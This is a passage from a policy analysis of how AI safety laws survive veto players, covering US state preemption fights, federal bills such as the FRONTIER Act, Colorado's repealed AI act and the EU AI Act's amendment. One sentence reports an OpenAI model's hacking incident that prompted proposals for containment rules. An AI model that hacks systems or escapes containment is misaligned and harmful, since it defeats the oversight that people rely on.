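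Republicans tried again in the autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the defence bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language, and Trump publicly backed the idea. In December they dropped the language from the bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

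The 60-vote threshold applied this time, so the bill needed at least seven votes from outside the Republican caucus. Preemption failed even though one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency and its president wanted it, much as the theory would predict. But Republicans also disagreed among themselves, which makes the case less clear evidence for the theory. Some wanted to preserve states' right to pass laws that protect children or prevent fraud. The provision never got a separate vote, so it may have lacked a simple majority too.

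### What the December 2025 order can do alone

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some remaining broadband money from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether federal standards or existing federal law could override state rules.

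An executive order directs federal officials but can't repeal or suspend state laws. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or an agency regulation authorized by Congress can override a state law. A president who wants to use an order against state laws therefore depends on other people, who may refuse.

The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. It could argue that the law places too heavy a burden on commerce between states, or that requiring a company to publish a safety framework compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Both arguments are uncertain. But if the Supreme Court ruled that the publication requirement was unconstitutional compelled speech, the ruling would threaten all three frontier laws. It would outlast the president who brought the case, and Congress couldn't reverse it with an ordinary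 statute.

Withholding money puts pressure on a state but leaves its law in force. The state can keep the law and give up the money, or go to court and argue that Congress never attached this condition to the grant. The two regulators have only the powers their statutes give them, and Congress wrote neither statute with the training of AI models in mind.

So far the order hasn't stopped states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July. The Justice Department, however, intervened in court against Colorado's AI act. A later president can revoke the order unilaterally, but any resulting court rulings would remain.

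The order also asked for a legislative proposal, in effect admitting that preemption needs Congress. The resulting White House framework would have Congress displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and would decide how their own agencies use AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the frontier laws cover and the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

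### From a ceiling on state rules to a floor

The most developed attempt at a trade came from the House. In early June 2026, a week after the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The draft still allowed states to regulate how people use AI.

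It was hard to judge which state laws that ban would displace. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said they would include a California requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper thought the wording could also cover the three frontier laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the frontier provisions as the most important part of the draft for many companies. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards.

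Because the draft limited the ban to three years, the ban would have lapsed in 2029 if Congress had passed it in 2026 and then agreed on nothing further. The states could then have regulated again. To extend the ban, opponents of state laws would have had to assemble a second coalition.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt to date but thought Congress shouldn't pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and expected resistance from both parties.

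Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising it. In July they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with six sponsors, three from each party. Its main duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office. The requirements increase with the developer's size. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive reports of critical incidents.

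The revision won the support of at least one opponent, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected that the June draft would bar states from imposing even light transparency rules. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the new bill displaces state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework covers, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states.

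That compromise protects most state AI laws but does little for the frontier ones, which deal only with catastrophic risk. California and New York would probably lose their own rules on frameworks and incident reports but gain a national audit requirement, which neither state had managed to enact itself. Illinois would gain less because it already requires audits. Whether this is a good trade for safety depends on how strict the federal audits are and how willing the Commerce Department is to enforce them. The three states' attorneys general, by contrast, can each enforce their own state's law even if a president objects.

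Some supporters of regulation remained dissatisfied with the FRONTIER Act (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). After an OpenAI model's hacking incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and asked for a September markup (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

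In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared it would prevent stronger rules later. Dziuda and Loeper's argument also applies to safety advocates, who have a reason to refuse a mild law if it will be hard to tighten, even if they prefer it to current law.

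Soon after the Democrats won both chambers in the November election, the proposals changed. Trahan produced a revision that would preserve state rules that are stricter than the federal ones. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

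| Proposal | Main federal provisions | Effect on state laws | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Frontier rules within a broad AI bill | Three-year ban on rules for developing models | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Displaces rules on the catastrophic risks it covers | In a House committee in September |
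| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (September) | Duty to design against catastrophe; power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled before the election |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency power to stop a model | States may go further | Outline, with no bill text yet |

The obvious explanation for the change is that Democrats are about to control both chambers and no longer need to offer preemption to get a hearing, but there may be other reasons. Beyer pointed to recent AI incidents and expert warnings, and Maloy, who gains nothing from a Democratic majority, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

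### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and decide which bills reach the floor, so Cruz will lose the power to cancel a markup. But Democrats will still need Republican senators to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

Suppose the state laws hold large developers throughout the country to a 4 on the 0-to-10 scale of strictness. The president's ideal point is 1 and the Democratic majorities' is 7, so 4 is in the core. The president would veto a stricter standard, and the Democrats would never schedule a bill that only removed the state laws. Before the election, a preemption bill needed votes from a few Democratic senators. Now it will need the support of the Democratic leadership in both chambers, so state laws should be safer from Congress than they were in 2025.

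Adding a second issue could break the deadlock. Suppose the president values a single national rulebook at 2 points, whatever its strictness, and the Democrats value the states' power to regulate at 1 point. The president would then sign a preemptive federal law with a strictness of up to 6, where the two extra points of strictness cancel out the gain from uniformity. The Democrats would accept anything from 5 up to their ideal of 7. A law between 5 and 6 could therefore pass, as long as the Republican senators whose votes are needed to end debate value uniformity as much as the president does. If the Democrats valued state power at 3 points, they would accept only a 7, and no deal would be possible. In this model, a compromise is possible only when uniformity is worth more to the president than state authority is to the Democrats.

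The SAFE AI Act's approach is hard to enact because a federal floor that leaves stricter state rules in place gives the president no uniformity, so in the model he signs nothing above 4. Overriding his veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, including many Republicans. The model doesn't predict that Congress will pass a federal standard, but the most likely one would look more like the FRONTIER Act, with duties stricter than the states' and preemption limited to the subject those duties cover. Smith and colleagues also think the election could bring a federal standard, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

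Republicans who want preemption know that their position will weaken in January, so they have reason to offer more for it before then. Schatz said before the election that Congress should take up AI safety in this session, but a Democrat who expects to write the bill in January has little reason to accept Cruz's terms in December.

The new majority can investigate AI companies without the president's support. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight of these companies. It advises them to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Committees could use hearings to ask whether the companies have kept to the September accord, which would put some pressure on them to comply even though the accord has no legal force.

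Two outcomes would count strongly against the model. In the first, the president, while still opposing regulation, signs a federal standard that is clearly stricter than the state laws, leaves those laws in place, and offers him nothing in return. In the second, a Democratic Congress passes broad preemption with no serious federal duties attached. In either case a veto player would have accepted a large loss. A signature after a catastrophic accident would be harder to interpret, because the accident might have changed what the president wanted. The best evidence of his position before such an accident is mixed. He opposed regulation in September, but the accord he signed that month leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law.

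If Congress passes nothing, that is only weak evidence for the veto-point model, because lobbying or a crowded calendar could produce the same result. Much stronger evidence would be a bill that had majority support in both chambers but fell short of 60 votes in the Senate or was vetoed by the president. No frontier AI bill has got that far yet.

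## Two American rules that did not last

While Congress passed no AI safety law, President Joe Biden regulated frontier developers for a time through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one section put duties on companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting that information.

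Developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training run, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do dangerous things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order didn't require companies to publish anything or to hold back a model that did badly in tests.

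Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted 448 days, and the reporting duty had lasted a little under a year. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but hadn't finished it when Trump took over. Officials would normally have needed a new round of public notice and comment to withdraw a finished regulation, so finishing it might have kept the duty in force longer.

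Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and to drop anything that conflicted with his policy. Some of that work survived. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, set up in the same week as the order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The White House budget office rewrote its rules on how agencies use AI but still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and test high-impact systems before using them. Acts of Congress require the office to issue such guidance, so Trump could change its content more easily than abolish it.

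The figure of 10²⁶ operations also lasted longer than the order, because the three state frontier laws use it and a president can't revoke a state statute. But the federal duty to report ended with the order, and no act of Congress has replaced it.

Colorado put its AI rules into statute, yet they did worse than the federal rules that depended on a friendly president. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* draws the usual lesson that rules of the federal kind are brittle and that Congress should put them into statute.

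### Colorado's act before its start date

Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The law is useful here because its record runs from signing to replacement, although it did not address catastrophic risk.

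Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to improve the act before it took effect in February 2026. He also told industry to use the time before then to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

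The legislature tried and failed to amend the law in its regular session of 2025. Polis then called a special session, where members could agree only to move the start date to 30 June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). That autumn a working group of legislators, officials and outside interests took over the work. On 17 March 2026 it published a proposal that its own members thought needed more work.

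On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists six constitutional claims in *xAI v. Weiser*, including that the act violated free speech and burdened commerce between states. The act exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI argued that this wrote discrimination into law. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law, four months after it promised such cases in its executive order.

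On 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the act. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the House passed the bill 57 to 6 and the Senate approved the final version 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May.

### Retreat or refinement

The replacement dropped most of what would have made companies look for discrimination in advance.

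| In the 2024 act | In the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Dropped |
| Disclosures to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Notice to anyone who interacts with an AI system | Only if the system influences one of the covered decisions |
| Documentation from developers to the businesses that use their systems | Kept, without the parts on evaluation methods and discrimination risks |
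| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Kept in simpler form, within 30 days |
| Right to correct data and ask for human review | Kept, with review only as far as is commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Kept, usually with 60 days to fix a violation first, until 2030 |

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the lost provisions important safety and testing requirements and adds that many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt. The sponsors disagreed. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Senate President James Coleman described the bill as the product of years of work to find rules that protect consumers and that businesses can reasonably follow.

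The law firm Mintz also saw the new Colorado act as a refinement, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI, while the new one covers technology that processes personal data to help make a decision about someone, if it "materially influences" the outcome. Mintz thinks this test reaches further than the old one because a company can't avoid it just by having a person approve each decision. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the scope significantly narrower.

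The lawyers disagree partly about when the law covers a tool, which officials have yet to settle. Weiser's draft rules of August 2026 asked the public to help choose between two tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The choice will decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting software.

On strictness, though, the new act is a retreat. Colorado's older civil rights laws still prohibit discrimination by an algorithm. The new act also voids contract clauses that shift a company's own liability for such discrimination to someone else, except for developers who documented a system properly and whose customers used it in an unintended way. But companies no longer have to check for discrimination before anyone complains, and requiring that was the main point of the 2024 act. A rejected applicant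 will get an explanation and can ask for a human review, but can hardly tell from a single case whether the software rejects one group more often than another.

The legislature didn't expect much enforcement work either. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of a full-time employee. One concession, the companies' right to fix violations, is set to expire on 1 January 2030 without anyone having to agree. The attorney general's duty to report on enforcement each January, starting in 2028, is in the same subsection, so it expires too, after two reports.

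### A veto that comes after the vote

A governor gets one chance to veto a bill, soon after it passes, but a company can challenge the law in court years later. If that company loses, another can sue on different grounds. A challenger can also affect the law without winning.

No judge has decided whether Colorado's 2024 act was constitutional. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) grants a request from both sides. Weiser agreed not to start enforcement or investigations, and xAI agreed to wait until the rules were final before asking for a preliminary injunction, which is a court order that suspends a law while the case goes on. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the parties said legislators would probably change the law soon anyway. Weiser therefore gave up little by agreeing, and the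 coming repeal was part of the reason for the agreement.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so one official's agreement was enough to suspend it. The statute therefore had the same weakness that Asterisk sees in executive orders. Asterisk suggests giving others a way to act when the responsible official doesn't. If the 2024 act had let rejected applicants sue companies under it, Weiser's agreement with xAI would not have bound them. But business groups would have fought such a provision hard, making the act more difficult to pass.

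The order mattered more than the quick repeal suggests, because SB 26-189 replaces the old provisions only from 1 January 2027 and does not change their start date. Read literally, the 2024 duties took effect on 30 June 2026 and will remain law until the end of December. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 act "never implemented". That is right in practice, because the only person who could enforce it has promised the court not to.

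The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to file its motion, and he can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge decides it. If Weiser adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI files on 12 January, and the judge denies the motion on 12 April, companies would be safe from penalties for anything they did before 27 April. That is nearly four months after the new act takes effect, and the period would be longer if he adopted the rules later.

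Davis Wright Tremaine read the order differently, as requiring a motion by 11 June 2026. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, lists no motion, and its latest entry is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. In *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act too. They may have less to challenge, since the legislature removed many of the provisions at issue, as EPIC notes.

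No final rules appear to have come out by early December, although the act requires them by 1 January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) dates the first draft to 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a hearing on 26 October. At the hearing, EPIC and other advocates pressed for stronger rules, while business groups wanted more time.

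Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules not bind anyone until twelve months after publication. Weiser had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement decisions, which is a fair point, especially as Weiser's term ends in January.

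Courts don't always help the challenger. xAI also sued over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed. The California case is a closer parallel to the frontier laws than the Colorado case, because the frontier laws also require companies to publish information. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still set a precedent against transparency laws nationwide.

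The Justice Department would find it harder to join a suit against a frontier AI law the way it joined the Colorado case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join equal protection suits that the attorney general certifies as important. SB 53 and similar laws don't mention race or sex, so the department would probably have to either ask a judge's permission to join or bring its own case.

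### Why the act fell

Neither rule lasted. Two chambers and a governor approved Colorado's act, but nobody ever enforced it. Biden's order needed only his approval, and it made developers report to the government for almost a year.

Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office in 2024 and in 2026, so few distinct veto players could have blocked the repeal. More of them might not have saved the law, though, because 34 of 35 senators and 57 of 65 representatives voted for the replacement, enough to pass it even if Colorado had required three-quarters of each chamber. Mark Baisley, a Republican, was among its sponsors, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who had sponsored the 2024 act, also led the replacement. He told CBS News that his first attempt had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new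 AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

In the spatial model's terms, the law was no longer in the core. Only a veto player who still preferred the 2024 text could have kept it in place, and it is hard to name one.

The final votes make the legislature look more united than it was. In 2025 its members couldn't agree on what should replace the act, so the text survived two sessions in which the governor wanted it changed. This is the best evidence from Colorado that disagreement protects a law, but here it protected only the text. Members who couldn't agree on a replacement could still agree to a delay, which was all that opponents needed for the time being.

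The late start date also weakened the act because nobody yet had a benefit to lose. By May 2026 no applicant had received an explanation or had a decision reconsidered under the act, so Colorado had no group like the beneficiaries who defended the federal health law in 2017. But the late date may also have prevented a veto, since Polis disliked the bill and signed it on the understanding that there was time to fix it.

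Governors Hochul of New York and Polis of Colorado did much the same thing at different times. Hochul settled her changes to the RAISE Act before she signed it, so they count as part of the difficulty of passing it. Polis obtained his changes two years after signing Colorado's act, so they count against its durability. A comparison of how long state laws last will therefore make Colorado look much more prone to changing its laws than New York.

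Even before a judge rules, a lawsuit can also change what legislators will accept. Suppose the 2024 act is an 8 on a strictness scale from 0 (no law) to 10, its sponsors prefer a 7, and the governor prefers a 3. If the act is sure to take effect, the sponsors will be one point from their ideal, so they will accept nothing below 6. If they see an even chance that a court will strike it down and leave no law, they expect to be four points from their ideal on average (half of one plus half of seven). They will then accept the governor's 3, which is also four points away.

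The dates suggest the suit did less than this in Colorado. Polis wanted changes from the day he signed, and the working group began before the executive order of December 2025 threatened states with litigation. The group's proposal came out three weeks before xAI sued. According to Bloomberg Government, the framework Polis released in March already left out bias audits and detailed mitigation plans. The bill that passed was roughly the same. The suit may have hurried legislators, but they also had a 30 June deadline and a session about to end. Rep. Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the original act, said it was normal for the legislature to leave a complicated bill until the last weeks.

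The burden on local firms explains more. The 2024 act applied to businesses that used AI to make decisions about people as well as to those that built it, so employers, landlords and lenders in every legislator's district faced new paperwork. On the day Polis signed the replacement, he also signed a bill on reviewing state regulations, which the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce defended as a way to make the state more competitive. According to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law*, several people that day, including Polis, said much the same about the replacement.

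Legislators responded mostly by reducing what each firm had to do. The new act has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor it removed exemptions that some federally regulated companies had. The cost of the assessments and programmes therefore seems to have been a bigger objection than the number of firms covered.

On this account, the frontier laws are in a better position than Colorado's was. Their duties fall on a few very large developers, some of which supported them, and California's have been in force since January 2026. The Illinois audit requirement is the most like Colorado's act, because it also starts well in the future and imposes a cost that companies can avoid if the legislature changes the law first. But few Illinois legislators have a constituent who will need to hire an auditor.

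## How the EU passed its AI Act and then postponed parts of it

Like Colorado, the EU postponed the most burdensome part of its AI law shortly before companies had to comply. But it didn't repeal that part, and it barely changed the rules for frontier developers, which were already in force. The AI Act took more than three years to become law, while its first amendment took about eight months.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It puts heavier duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts. These developers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and sets extra duties for developers of models judged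 to carry systemic risk. That chapter is the closest European equivalent of the American frontier laws.

### Who can stop an EU law

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure, which starts with a proposal from the European Commission. Parliament and the national governments can ask for a proposal but can't force the Commission to make one. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal that the other two haven't yet adopted, as it did in 2025 with a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

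The governments vote in the Council, usually by qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, together containing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, and an abstention counts as a vote against. The governments normally have to be unanimous to change a proposal in a way that the Commission opposes.

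The voting rule lets a few large states stop a new law but doesn't let them repeal an old one. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 states can't reach the required 65% without at least one of them. The three still need one ally to block a law, because blocking takes at least four states, but that ally can be as small as Malta. To repeal a law, they would need at least 12 more states with another 18% of the population, as well as the support of the Commission and Parliament.

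Parliament first votes by a simple majority of votes cast, so abstentions count for neither side. If it can't agree with the Council, the text goes to a second reading, where Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to amend or reject the Council's version. If they still disagree, a joint committee can try one last time to agree on a text. Few laws get that far, because the institutions usually settle their differences before the first reading ends.

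They do so in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament sends its rapporteur, the member in charge of the bill, and members from other political groups. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the Council. Each side brings a mandate its institution has approved, and the negotiators work through a table that shows the competing texts side by side, with a last column for the compromise.

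Much of this happens in private because an offer on one article often depends on a concession on another. If the offer became public first, the people who stood to lose would attack it before the negotiators could show what they had got in return. Privacy also lets a government abandon a position without a visible defeat. But voters then have a hard time finding out who traded away what. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament couldn't automatically keep the compromise column secret during talks.

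The negotiators also become agenda setters. Both institutions still have to approve the deal, and members of Parliament can propose amendments. But any change reopens negotiations on the whole deal, so in practice the institutions mostly accept or reject the text as it stands.

### Adding rules for models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, so it had no chapter on general-purpose models, which have no fixed use. The Council and Parliament added that chapter later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before the Council agreed on its position, and by the following summer Parliament wanted much stronger rules than the Council did.

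| Stage | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk duties for general-purpose systems, in a form that the Commission would decide later |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Every developer of a "foundation model" must assess and reduce its risks, with help from independent experts |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
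| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, and risk duties for those with systemic risk |

By autumn 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for models in general. They argued in a paper that the law should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation". Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers, and both had lobbied against the rules. The three governments could have blocked the whole Act with the support of one more.

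Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks over three days. The three governments gave up self-regulation and accepted binding duties backed by fines. In return, the risk duties applied only to models above a high threshold, which very few had passed at the time, and developers of smaller open-source models got lighter paperwork. Developers could also follow a code of practice to show compliance, and the Commission couldn't fine them before August 2026.

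Parliament dropped its demands for risk duties on smaller models and a compulsory role for independent experts. It also accepted exceptions to the complete ban it had wanted on live facial recognition by police in public places, for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. But it got bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and a duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights. The Commission had to abandon its principle of regulating only the uses of AI, but it became the sole enforcer of the rules on models, through a new AI Office.

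France and Germany hesitated until shortly before the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*).

The dispute supports the claim that veto players make AI safety law milder. Three governments could credibly threaten to block the Act, and the final model rules were narrower than Parliament's. But Parliament had a veto too, and used it to keep the rules binding. The governments couldn't remove the chapter on models and keep the rest, because Parliament could then reject the Act. They wanted one European rulebook for AI, since the likely alternative was a growing number of national ones. The parliamentary election due in June 2024 also put pressure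 on both sides, because if talks had failed that winter, a new Parliament would have taken over the Act.

### A code in place of standards

The Act describes model developers' duties in general terms. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began.

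The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral signed even though its objections had helped delay the Act less than two years earlier.

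A code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. It referred developers to the code.

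The Commission had relied on standards for high-risk systems from the start. In May 2023 it asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers companies' internal procedures for controlling quality, came out in October 2026. The others are still in development.

Companies could legally have complied without the standards, but they would have had to decide for themselves what counted as, for example, adequate accuracy or human oversight, and hope that regulators agreed. Many governments were also late in setting up those regulators. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a finding by Parliament's think tank that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their national contact point was. The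 deadline had been August 2025.

### The first amendment

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that changes many rules at once. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those in products. The Council and Parliament preferred to make these two final dates the fixed start dates. That ruled out an earlier start, but also meant that the duties would begin without a further decision by the Commission.

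The governments agreed on their position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. When the trilogue began, all three institutions already agreed on the delay. Even so, IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that the 28 April session, which was supposed to be the last, broke down.

The main issue negotiators couldn't agree on was how far the AI Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that they also disagreed about a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The Next Web (2026) describes that ban as common ground, so the disagreement was probably about its wording.

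Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the deal on 29 June.

Parliament's own briefing on the Act gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, confirms the June dates. The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the text published there, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July. It appeared on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. By default, EU laws enter into force 20 days after publication. That would have been 13 August, too late to prevent the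 duties from starting, so legislators shortened the wait to three days.

| Part of the Act | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
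| Machinery | High-risk duties under the AI Act | Similar duties under machinery law, by August 2028 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Companies must support learning, with no set level |
| Banned practices | Eight, since February 2025 | The same eight, plus a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
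| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Code of practice for models | Commission may approve it and give it general validity | Commission publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate |
| AI Office's power over AI systems | Supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model | Sole enforcer for most of those systems, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |

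The amendment changed only the paragraph on the status of codes of practice in the chapter on models. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU, but developers may still rely on a code it has judged adequate.

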